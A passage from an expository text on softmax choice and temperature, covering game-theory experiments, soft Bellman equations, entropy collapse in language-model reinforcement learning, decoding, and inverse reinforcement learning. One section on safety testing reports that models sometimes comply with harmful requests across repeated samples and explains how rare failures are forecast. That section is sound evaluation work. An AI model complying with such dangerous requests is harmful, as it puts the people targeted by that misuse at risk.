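At β = 3, if everyone responds each month to the previous month's shares, a group that starts with 51% on A moves to 51.5%, then 52.2%, passes 90% after a year and settles at 93%. A group that starts with 49% on A settles at 7%. Two groups with identical tastes, payoffs and temperature can end up mostly using different apps because of a small difference at the start.

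A temporary change in payoffs can also have a lasting effect. Suppose 7% of the group uses A, and A's maker starts paying every user of A a bonus. A bonus of 0.13 raises A's share only to 17%. A bonus of 0.14 raises it to 96%, and 93% still use A after the maker stops paying. Temperature makes each person's probability of choosing A change smoothly with the payoffs, but the group's share can still jump.

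If everyone used B and followed argmax, no one would switch until the bonus exceeded 1. Noise makes an established convention much easier to overturn. At β = 2 or below, no convention lasts, and the shares return to 50% after the bonus ends.

### Which convention noise favours

The two apps are equally good, so noise has no reason to favour either. Other coordination games are less balanced. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe one in which two people choose high or low effort on a joint project, and the result depends on whoever does less. With an effort cost of 0.6 per unit, each person's payoffs are:

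| | Other person: high | Other person: low |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Low effort | 0.4 | 0.4 |

High effort by both players is an equilibrium, and so is low effort by both, with half the payoff. But low effort is *risk-dominant*, meaning that it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either. Its expected payoff is then 0.4, compared with 0.3 for high effort.

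The two people now revise their choices one at a time, in random order, using the Boltzmann rule at β = 10. When both choose high effort, switching to low loses 0.4, and the person revising switches 1.8% of the time. When both choose low effort, switching to high loses 0.6, and the person revising switches only 0.25% of the time. The pair therefore leaves the better equilibrium more easily than the worse one, just as a Metropolis search leaves a shallow local optimum more easily than a deep one. In the long run, both choose low effort 88% of the time and both choose high effort 12%. At β = 20, both choose low effort 98% of the time.

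In *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*, Blume (1993) studied this kind of process in large populations where each person interacts only with neighbours. In two-action coordination games like this one, the population spends almost all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium when the noise is small enough. In a follow-up, Blume found that people who always make the best response to their neighbours also reach that equilibrium if they revise in random order.

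McKelvey and Palfrey's equilibrium leads to the same choice in the effort game. At β = 0, both people choose at random, and low effort is slightly better against a random partner. As β rises gradually, the equilibrium moves steadily towards low effort.

How long selection takes depends on who interacts with whom. In the app example at β = 3, if everyone responds to the whole group and revises at random times, the wait for chance alone to move the group from one app to the other roughly triples for every ten people added. In a group of a thousand, the wait would be roughly 10⁵⁰ rounds. The starting point then determines which app people use, and a theorem about the long run is not useful for predicting it.

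### What people do in experiments

Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt tested the Nash prediction that a bigger prize for Ann changes only Bob's choices. In their experiment, published in 2001, pairs of people played such a game once for money. When the players who wanted to match earned 80 cents for a match on either side, about half of them chose each side. When the experimenters raised the prize on one side to 320 cents, 96% chose that side, although the Nash prediction was still 50%. Among their opponents, 84% chose the other side, close to the predicted 87.5%.

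Quantal response equilibrium correctly predicts that a player with a bigger prize on one side chooses that side more often, but no single temperature fits both sets of choices. Against the opponents' actual choices, going for the big prize gained 11 cents on average, so a rate of 96% implies a temperature of about 3.5 cents. The opponents gained 37 cents on average by avoiding that side, so their rate of 84% implies a temperature of about 22 cents.

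In another of their games, the traveller's dilemma, an airline has lost identical items belonging to two travellers. Each traveller separately claims between 180 and 300 cents. The airline pays both of them the lower claim, but adds a bonus for the traveller who claimed less and deducts an equal penalty from the one who claimed more. A traveller does best by claiming one cent less than the other whenever the other claims more than 180, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 180.

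With a bonus and penalty of 180 cents, about 80% of people claimed the minimum. With a bonus and penalty of 5 cents, about 80% claimed the maximum, although the Nash prediction is the same in both cases. When the penalty is small, a high claim costs little, and it costs even less because others are likely to claim high too. Someone facing a claim of 300 gains only 4 cents by claiming 299 instead of 300.

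Goeree and colleagues discuss a related experiment in which two sellers choose prices between 60 and 160. The cheaper seller sells one unit, and the other has to match the lower price and sells only a fraction of a unit. Undercutting the other seller always raises profit, so the Nash price is 60. Prices averaged just under 70 when the fraction was 0.2 and 121 when it was 0.8.

No mixture of Nash players and people choosing at random could produce an average of 121, because random prices would average only 110. Each seller's noise raises the price the other should charge, and this feeds back until both prices are high. Quantal response equilibrium predicted averages of 78 and 128, using a noise level estimated from an earlier experiment on a different game. These predictions are better evidence for the theory than a close fit obtained by adjusting the noise level to match the prices would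 be.

Adding noise also corrects the Nash prediction about volunteering. Suppose everyone in a group gains 0.8 if at least one member volunteers, and each volunteer pays 0.2. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, each person volunteers so much less often as the group grows that the chance that nobody volunteers rises from 12.5% in a group of three to 22% in a group of twelve. In an experiment with these payoffs, the share of groups without a volunteer instead fell steadily over that range. In the model with a fixed amount of noise, each person's chance of volunteering never falls below about 10%, however large the group, so a very large group almost always has a volunteer.

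The centipede game is harder to explain. Two players take turns, and each can either take the larger share of a pot and end the game, or pass, which doubles the pot and gives the other player the chance to take the larger share. At the first turn, taking gives the first player 40 cents and the second 10. At the fourth and last turn, the second player can take 320 cents or pass and get 160, so taking is clearly better. Knowing this, the first player should take at the third turn, and the same reasoning works back to the first turn. People rarely follow it:

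| Share of players who take | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning backwards from the end | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Observed | 7% | 38% | 64% | 75% |
| Fitted quantal response equilibrium | 16% | 27% | 37% | 69% |

The fitted model captures the rise from turn to turn, but not its size. Goeree and colleagues make the odds depend on the ratio of the payoffs, rather than on their difference as in the Boltzmann rule. They point out that the Boltzmann rule would make choices much more precise as the stakes double, whereas a quarter of players still pass at the last turn, giving up 160 cents.

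### Can any behaviour be made to fit?

The general version of quantal response equilibrium, which lets researchers choose the noise to suit each game, is impossible to refute. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) prove in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that, for any game with a finite number of actions, any choice probabilities other than zero and one are a quantal response equilibrium for some errors that average zero. This still holds if the errors on different actions must be independent, or if they must have the same distribution, but not if both conditions apply.

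Errors that average zero can still make a player choose the worse of two actions most of the time. For example, a player might choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 2 by picking whichever seems better. The player estimates the better action without error, but the estimate of the worse one is off by +2 nine times in ten and by −18 otherwise, which averages zero. The worse action therefore seems to be worth 3, and the player chooses it, 90% of the time.

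Goeree and colleagues reply that nobody uses such errors. In practice, researchers assume independent and identically distributed errors, as in the Boltzmann rule, and these never make the worse of two actions the more likely choice. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) states the restrictions directly, without mentioning errors. It requires that every action has some chance of being chosen, that probabilities change smoothly with payoffs, that an action becomes more likely when its own expected payoff rises, and that better actions are more likely than worse ones.

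In the game with the 320-cent prize, these conditions require the first player to choose the prize side more than half the time and the opponent to avoid it between 50% and 87.5% of the time. Only 19% of possible pairs of probabilities qualify, including the observed pair, 96% and 84%. The conditions rule out much less in a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always pays more than cooperating, because they allow any rate of cooperation below 50%.

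Haile and colleagues accept that such restrictions can be tested, and recommend comparing behaviour across related games while holding the errors fixed. They note that researchers typically estimate a new noise level for each version of a game. One study tested whether the noise level was the same across its games and rejected that hypothesis, and another found that a single level predicted poorly. The best-fitting level seems to change with payoff size and players' experience.

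The reply rebuts the charge that the theory is empty, but it supports less than researchers often claim. The experiments are good evidence that people respond smoothly to payoffs and that their mistakes influence one another. Despite the success with prices, the experiments give little reason to think that a person's temperature stays the same from game to game.

### What a fixed temperature misses

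Under the Boltzmann rule the best action is always the most likely one, so no temperature can represent a systematic bias. If someone picks an action worth 9 over one worth 10 in 80% of cases, raising $T$ brings the predicted frequency of that choice no higher than 50%. To fit the bias, a modeller has to change the utilities or the beliefs. In a study of games like Ann and Bob's, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected the standard model and then fitted the data by assuming that players dislike risk.

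Habit affects the order of choices as well as how often people make each one. Someone who chooses daily between A and B, worth 10 and 9, by the Boltzmann rule at $T = 1$ takes A 73% of the time and switches between the two on 39% of days. Another person repeats yesterday's choice nine days out of ten and uses the Boltzmann rule on the tenth. That person also takes A 73% of the time, so a temperature estimated from the totals is the same for both, but the second person switches on only 4% of days.

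People can also share errors. If a hundred people choose independently, each with a 73% chance of taking A, the number who take it will nearly always be between 60 and 86. If they all rely on the same faulty forecast, all hundred may choose B. In a group of a thousand app users, independent errors would take about 10⁵⁰ rounds to overturn a convention. A false rumour that makes everyone overrate the other app by 0.14 could overturn it within a few years of monthly choices.

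An equilibrium also doesn't describe how people learn to play it. At β = 5, Ann's equilibrium probability of heads is 60%. If she and Bob start at random and each then responds only to the other's probabilities in the previous round, they never reach the equilibrium. Ann soon alternates between two rounds of almost certainly choosing heads and two of almost certainly choosing tails, and Bob follows a similar cycle. Over many rounds each chooses heads about half the time, so their totals look like those of coin tosses even though their choices are almost perfectly predictable. If they respond instead to the average of all past rounds, their play settles down to the equilibrium.

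Even a process that follows the Metropolis rule exactly can stay far from the Boltzmann proportions for a long time. At $T = 0.5$, the search over solutions worth 9, 4 and 10 should eventually spend 88% of its time at the 10. But after a thousand tries, a search that starts at the 9 has about a 98% chance of never having reached the 10. The same thing happens in glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast for its atoms to settle into their lowest-energy arrangement. The structure of a piece of glass therefore depends on how it cooled as well as on its present temperature.

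A constant flow of beginners can keep a population permanently away from equilibrium. Suppose experienced players choose among A, B and C at $T = 0.5$, beginners choose at $T = 5$, and beginners arrive as fast as experienced players leave. If half the population is experienced, 67% of all choices are A, 25% are B and 8% are C. The odds of A over B imply a temperature of 1, but the odds of A over C imply 2.4.

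## Temperature over many steps: planning, reinforcement learning and language models

An agent that makes many choices in a row has to allow for its own later noise, much as players in a game allow for each other's. The value of an action depends on what the agent will do afterwards, so temperature changes what actions are worth as well as how the agent chooses among them. Rare mistakes also add up. An agent with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step completes a 100-step plan only 37% of the time.

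### Two Bellman equations

In a Markov decision process, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,E[V(s')]$$

The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1 and gives later rewards less weight. The mathematician Richard Bellman's equation completes the loop by defining the value of a state from the values of its actions. There is a hard version, for an agent that follows argmax at every step, and a soft one:

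$$V_{\text{hard}}(s) = \max_a Q(s,a), \qquad V_{\text{soft}}(s) = T \ln \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/T}$$

The soft formula is the value of a menu with the entropy bonus, which Pitis's axioms imply. Here, though, every later state is also a menu with its own bonus.

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The first leads to a room with one prize worth 10. The second leads to a room with ten prizes worth 9 each, from which the agent can take one. The hard equation values the rooms at 10 and 9, so the agent takes the first door. At $T = 1$, the soft equation values the second room at 9 + ln 10, or 11.3, and the agent takes the second door 79% of the time. If the agent used the same Boltzmann rule but valued each room by its average prize, it would take the second door only 27% of the time. The soft equation therefore draws the agent towards states that offer many good options, in addition to adding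 noise to each choice.

These bonuses can add up over a long future. According to Pitis, the soft agent with $n$ actions loses at most $T \ln n/(1-\gamma)$ in average return compared with argmax. With three actions and $T = 1$, this limit is 1.1 units for a single choice but 110 units when γ is 0.99.

### When the soft equation has no solution

The soft equation has exactly one solution for any discount factor below 1. Pitis also considers actions with a discount factor above 1, which scale up the value of everything that follows, as some investments do. In an example with one state and two actions, the safe action has a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.5, and the risky action has a reward of −25 and a discount factor of 2.

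Always playing safe is worth 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. Taking the risky action once and then playing safe is worth −25 + 2 × 20 = 15, and taking it twice first is worth only 5. An argmax agent therefore never takes it. A Boltzmann agent always takes it some of the time:

| β | Chance of the risky action | Average discount factor | Soft value | Actual average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity (argmax) | 0% | 0.50 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
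| 0.6 | 5.6% | 0.58 | 20.2 | 19.3 |
| 0.4 | 23% | 0.84 | 21.3 | 13.0 |
| 0.2 | – | – | none | – |

As β falls, the soft value rises while the actual return drops. The gap between them is the value of all the later entropy bonuses. The risky action doubles these bonuses along with everything else.

The solution disappears below β = (1/5) ln(27/4), or about 0.38. The risky action doubles the state's value, so a higher value makes that action more attractive, and the extra weight on it raises the value again. These increases die out only if the average discount factor stays below 1. At the threshold, the agent takes the risky action a third of the time, and the average discount factor is ⅔ × 0.5 + ⅓ × 2 = 1. At β = 0.2, applying the soft equation repeatedly from a starting value of 20 gives 21.6, 23.1, 24.8, 27.1, 30.7 and 36.9, and the values grow without limit.

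Pitis addresses this problem with an axiom called horizon continuity, which requires the far future to stop mattering eventually under every policy. Together with a technical condition, the axiom guarantees that the soft equation has a single finite solution at every temperature. An action may still have a discount factor of 2 if the states after it always have factors low enough to cancel the growth. The axiom excludes the one-state example because an agent there could take the risky action forever, so it gives no finite answer for that example.

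### Why training uses an entropy bonus

Increasing the temperature never improves the average return of an agent that has solved its problem exactly. Designers still have three reasons to reward entropy during training, because the agent has not yet solved its problem.

An agent can't keep learning about an action it has stopped trying, and a bonus for randomness helps by keeping the agent exploring. The bonus also makes gradual improvement easier. Most training methods change a policy in small steps, in whichever direction raises the average reward. Argmax gives these methods no gradient to follow because a small change usually leaves the chosen action the same, whereas Boltzmann probabilities change smoothly.

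Soft actor-critic, a widely used method for training simulated robots, works this way. As *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) describes it, one neural network, the critic, estimates $Q$. Training reduces the squared gap between that estimate and the reward plus the discounted soft value of the next state. A second network, the actor, learns a policy to maximize the critic's estimates plus $T$ times the policy's entropy. A robot can move its joints in infinitely many ways, so the program can't sum exponentials over all possible actions. Instead, it samples actions from the policy and averages $Q - T \ln \pi$, which gives the same soft value if the policy follows the Boltzmann rule.

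The third reason is robustness. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021), Eysenbach and Levine prove that training with an entropy bonus also prepares an agent for an adversary that can alter its rewards and the way its world responds, within a budget. The result extends the imaginary adversary of Ortega and Lee from a single choice to a sequence of choices. However, the mathematics determines which changes are covered, and these may not include the ones a designer is worried about. An earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), shows that for any set of possible rewards, some reward function makes entropy-regularised training produce the best worst-case policy. But the proof builds this reward function from the robust policy, so a designer would have to solve the robust problem first.

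*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) reports a direct test. The experimenters trained agents at several temperatures on two simulated tasks, a swinging pendulum and a one-legged hopping robot, without outside disturbance. They then added random noise to the agents' movements and counted how often each agent satisfied its safety constraints over 100 runs. Agents trained at higher temperatures withstood the noise better but earned less reward, because they avoided valuable states in which many actions lead to failure. The two doors show the same effect. The soft value includes almost no bonus on a narrow ledge where only one of three moves is safe, but it includes $T \ln 3$ per step on a wide path with three equally good moves.

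In this test, each trained agent always took its policy's most likely action. The temperature had changed which states the agent sought out, and that benefit remained without randomness in its choices. Researchers still do not fully understand where the robustness comes from, according to *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

### Training a language model towards a reward

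A language model writes one token at a time, and each token is an action. The state is the text so far. Training often ends with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and a score for each whole answer serves as the reward. The score may come from a second model that predicts human ratings, or from a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is right. In the standard objective, developers subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model $\pi_0$:

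$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - T\,D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $y$ is a whole answer and $r(y)$ is its reward. This is decision free energy with the starting model as the default policy, so the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r(y)/T}$ and then rescales, which statisticians call an exponential tilt. Suppose the starting model solves a problem 1% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The best policy solves it 7% of the time at $T = 0.5$, 60% at $T = 0.2$ and 99.5% at $T = 0.1$. If the starting model solved it only once in a billion attempts, the best policy would solve it 0.002% of the time at $T = 0.1$, and $T$ would have to fall below 0.05 for the success rate to reach 50%.

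The formula describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach. Training reinforces answers that the model writes, and a model that samples a few answers per problem will almost never write a solution whose probability is one in a billion. The penalty also keeps the model's output close to fluent text and limits how far the model can exploit errors in the reward.

Some developers update the reference model during training. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, periodically replace it with the current model. If training reached the optimum before each replacement, the tilts would multiply, and after $n$ rounds the model would have the optimal policy for the original reference at temperature $T/n$. An updated reference therefore limits how fast the model changes but not how much it changes in total.

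Ayoub and colleagues needed the KL penalty because they also rewarded the model less for longer reasoning. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the reward for a correct answer shrank by a constant factor with each reasoning token. With a factor of 0.999, for example, a correct answer after 200 reasoning tokens would earn 82% of the full reward. Without the KL penalty, a model trained with this discount may learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. When the penalty was used, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B answered 91% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly both with and without the discount, but the discount shortened its average answer from 218 tokens to 170. The discount also reflects the computation used in deliberation more closely than KL divergence does, because computing time grows with the number of tokens.

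They trained with random choice and then tested with the most likely token at each step, as the robustness experiment did with its robots.

### How reinforcement learning uses up entropy

Unless training strongly protects entropy, it tends to make a model less and less random. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a feedback loop. Training raises the probability of tokens that worked, which concentrates the policy on them. The model then explores less and finds fewer new ways to succeed, so training reinforces an even narrower set of tokens.

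Reinforcing a success does not always lower entropy. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, raising the likely one to 95% cuts the entropy from 0.47 bits to 0.29. Raising the unlikely one to 20% increases it to 0.72. Entropy falls in practice because the tokens that earn above-average rewards are mostly ones the model already favours. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, prove that the change in entropy depends on this correlation and find that it stays mostly positive throughout training. In runs without any countermeasure, they could predict test performance $R$ from entropy $H$:

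$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the run. Performance rises as entropy falls, up to a maximum of $b - a$ when entropy reaches zero.

They then held back the updates to the tokens most responsible for the loss of entropy. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a summary of the work for users of a training library, reports results on seven sets of mathematics problems. The baseline was GRPO, a common method that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces the better ones. A KL penalty on those tokens alone kept entropy more than ten times higher than under plain GRPO. It raised the average score from 38.6% to 40.6% for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 45.8% to 52.2% for one with 32 billion.

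Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, provide stronger evidence that a model can gain accuracy without losing entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 problems and switched on an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Accuracy on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, kept rising and passed that of a run without the bonus, whose entropy collapsed. The formula therefore describes plain training, and its ceiling is not a limit on the model itself.

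They trace part of the collapse to a safety limit in GRPO. The usual setting stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once it has grown by 20% in one round of updates. A token at 50% can then go to 60%, but one at 1% can only go to 1.2%. Raising the limit to 28% prevented the collapse and even increased entropy. Jin and colleagues also found that training made the model more confident in both right and wrong answers and narrowed the gap in confidence between them. This was worse when entropy fell further.

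Simpler remedies are less reliable. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that sampling at a higher temperature during training delays the collapse but does not prevent it. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), a GRPO run lost most of its entropy within about 175 steps. Adding a constant entropy bonus made entropy fluctuate wildly from about the same point, and test scores levelled off in both runs. With an adaptive bonus, entropy stayed stable and scores kept improving. Part of the difficulty may be that a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, nearly all of them wrong at any given point, and a plain entropy bonus rewards it for spreading probability over the wrong ones.

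### Temperature per token is not temperature per answer

A language model's temperature setting acts on one token at a time, so lowering it in the model before reinforcement learning does not do the same job as that training, even if the training mainly concentrates the model on answers it already favours. The setting raises every token's probability to the power 1/$T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, so $T = 0.5$ squares the probabilities before rescaling. At $T = 0$ the model always takes the most likely token, which engineers call greedy decoding.

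Suppose the first token of an answer is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Ten different answers start with A, each with an overall probability of 0.06, and only one starts with B, with an overall probability of 0.4. The answer that starts with B is the most likely, but greedy decoding never produces it because it chooses A as the first token.

| Method | Starts with A | Gives B's answer |
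|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, $T$ = 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Square the token probabilities, $T$ = 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| Greedy decoding, $T$ = 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Square the whole-answer probabilities | 18% | 82% |
| Raise whole-answer probabilities to the 4th power | 0.5% | 99.5% |

Squaring token probabilities gives A a weight of 0.6² = 0.36 and B a weight of 0.16. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers gives A's ten answers a total weight of only 10 × 0.06² = 0.036. At a temperature of 1, the two methods give the same distribution. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that sampling token by token then draws exactly from the model's distribution over whole answers, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities.

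The soft Bellman equation explains the difference at other temperatures. If the reward for each token is the logarithm of its probability, then at $T = 0.5$ the state after B is worth 0, because what follows is certain, and the state after A is worth 0.5 × ln(10 × 0.1²) = −1.15. A Boltzmann rule that includes these later values takes B 82% of the time, the same as squaring the probabilities of whole answers. The usual temperature setting leaves these values out, so the chance of choosing a token doesn't depend on what can follow it.

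However, the most probable whole answer does not always give the most probable solution. If A's ten answers were ten wordings of the same solution, the model would assign that solution a probability of 60% and B 40%, yet squaring the probabilities of whole answers would still favour B. This is the paraphrase problem again, since a solution that can be worded in many ways has its probability divided among them.

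### Sampling from sharpened answers

Nobody can list every possible answer to square its probability. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use a version of the Metropolis rule, which needs only the ratio between two answers' probabilities. Their program raises whole-answer probabilities to the fourth power in these steps:

1. Write a block of 192 tokens.
2. Pick a random point in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
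3. Accept or reject the new version according to the ratio of the two sharpened probabilities, corrected for how likely the model was to propose each rewrite.
4. After ten such attempts, write another block and repeat.

They compared this with a lower token temperature and with a model they trained using GRPO on mathematics problems only. The scores are percentages of problems solved on the first attempt.

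| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Lower token temperature | Sharpened whole answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, programming | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Without any training, the method comes close to reinforcement learning in the first row and beats it in the others. But lowering the token temperature alone accounts for 19 of the 25 points gained in the first row. The large lead in the last row is partly due to GRPO having made that model worse at programming. Sharpening whole answers also required about nine times as many tokens as writing one answer normally. *Power-SMC* (2026) samples from the same sharpened distribution 7 to 40 times faster, with equal or better accuracy in 13 of 16 comparisons.

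On harder problems, sharpening no longer resembles reinforcement learning. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, repeated the experiment with newer models and allowed up to 8,192 tokens per answer. On the mathematics test from the first row, sharpening raised accuracy by only 2.4 to 3.5 points over sampling at a token temperature of 0.6, while reinforcement learning raised it by 13 points for each model. On AIME problems, sharpening gave no consistent gain. It also increased the share of answers that never reached a conclusion from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition from 7% to 13%.

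They then let a small untrained model, Qwen3-4B-Base, write most of each answer itself. Only where its favourite next token differed from that of its trained counterpart, at about 4% of positions, did they insert the trained model's choice:

| Method | AIME problems solved on the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10.0% |
| Untrained model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Untrained model with the trained model's choice at about 4% of tokens | 18.4% |
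| Trained model | 19.3% |

Choosing decisively at those positions does not alone explain the benefit. When Zhang and colleagues kept the same opening but inserted the untrained model's most probable tokens, accuracy reached only 14.7%. No token temperature would have reliably produced the better choices, because lowering it favours the tokens that are already most probable under the untrained model at each step.

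The combined writer also kept more variety than the trained model. Given 256 attempts at each problem, it solved 67.5% of the problems at least once, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. The combined writer needs both models running at every step, so Zhang and colleagues use it to find where the gain comes from and do not recommend it for practical use.

### Why temperature zero is not always repeatable

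A language model can give different answers to the same question under greedy decoding, even though greedy decoding involves no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from Thinking Machines, reports that a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers when prompted with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in Queens and 8 that he was born in New York City.

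The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Someone's answer can therefore change depending on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

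These differences are tiny, but they can reverse an argmax choice when two tokens nearly tie, and all later tokens then depend on the changed one. Thinking Machines fixed the problem by making the chips add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fix increased the run time from 26 to 42 seconds.

Greedy decoding gives repeatable answers, but they can be a poor guide to how a model usually behaves. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) compares greedy decoding with sampling at a temperature of 0.6. Average accuracy under the two methods differed by at most 1.7 points for Qwen2.5-Math, but by 12 to 18 points for a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, because greedy decoding made the reasoning model repeat itself endlessly.

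### How one answer per prompt misses rare failures

Safety tests often give a model each harmful request once and record whether it refuses. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request 20 times, five at each of four temperatures, and another model classified each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

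Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got different verdicts across the 20 answers. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% did, though inconsistent judging accounts for some of these. Unstable verdicts were concentrated in unclear cases. In a closer study of Llama 3.1 8B, nearly 90% of requests for copyrighted text had unstable verdicts, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm did.

For the same model, a single answer matched the most common verdict 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at a temperature of 1. Larsen recommends taking more samples at higher temperatures to improve this agreement. However, this agreement is the wrong measure for rare failures. If a model complies with a dangerous request once in 20 attempts, the most common verdict is a refusal, so a single refusal matches it but doesn't show that the model sometimes complies.

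*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour being tested for. Suppose every prompt in a test of 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. Asking each prompt once gives only a 9.5% chance of seeing any failure, but a million user queries would produce about a hundred failures. If all the risk instead came from one prompt with a 10% chance of failure, the same test would miss it nine times in ten. Anyone who found that prompt and tried it ten times would have a 65% chance of producing the failure.

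Testers can estimate these probabilities by sampling many answers. They can also calculate the exact probability of a specific harmful answer by multiplying the model's token probabilities, even if that answer never appears in a sample.

Jones and colleagues use the ten highest failure probabilities in a test to predict the highest one in a much larger set of prompts. They found that, for the riskiest prompts, the negative logarithm of this probability shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts fails 1 time in a million and the worst of 1,000 fails 1 time in 10,000. The negative logarithm has shrunk by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 prompts will fail about 1 time in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 time in 60.

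Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did, so it does not cover people who adapt their questions to get past a refusal.

Testers also have to use the temperature at which the model will run. If a harmful answer depends on one token with a probability of 1%, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts that to about 0.01%, and greedy decoding avoids the token. But if the harmful token is slightly more likely than a refusal, greedy decoding selects it almost every time, so lowering the temperature can make an occasional failure consistent.

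## Inferring goals from noisy choices

An observer can also use a choice rule in reverse, to infer what someone wants from what they do. Economists estimate demand this way, and AI developers use the same approach to teach machines what people value. The inferred goals depend on how random the observer assumes people's choices are.

### Eight cups of tea in ten

Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee on eight days out of ten. By Bayes' rule, an observer should weigh each possible pair of utilities by how probable it makes those choices. Under argmax, a person who prefers one drink always chooses it. A single contrary choice therefore rules out every pair of utilities except an exact tie, which is compatible with any split. If the person chooses tea all ten times, the observer learns only that the person likes tea at least as much as coffee, not how large any difference is.

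Under the Boltzmann rule, the frequencies do reveal it:

$$EU(\text{tea}) - EU(\text{coffee}) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{P(\text{tea})}{P(\text{coffee})}$$

If an agent chooses tea over coffee 8 times out of 10, the estimated utility gap is ln 4, or about 1.39, at β = 1, but only 0.69 at β = 2. Ten choices are weak evidence. At β = 1 the estimate has a standard error of 0.79, so coffee could still be slightly better. If the agent chooses tea 800 times out of 1,000, the standard error falls to 0.08.

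### Learning from taxi drivers

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) applies this idea to sequences of actions. It infers a reward function that explains observed behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds good behaviour for a given reward function. Under argmax, the problem has useless solutions, such as a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every action optimal.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead assume that people choose better paths exponentially more often. They describe each path by a list of features $f$, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and give each feature a weight θ:

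$$P(\text{path}) \propto e^{\theta \cdot f(\text{path})}$$

The program starts with arbitrary weights and computes the average features of the model's paths. If real drivers use more motorway than the model predicts, it raises the weight on motorway. At the best fit, the model's averages match the drivers' averages. Many distributions over paths have those averages, but the fitted model's distribution has the highest entropy, so it adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the averages.

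Ziebart and colleagues collected more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They trained their model on a fifth of the usable trips and used it to predict routes for the other 7,403, given each trip's start and destination.

| Method | Average share of the route predicted | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Boltzmann choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
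| Boltzmann choice among whole paths | 78.8% | 53.0% |

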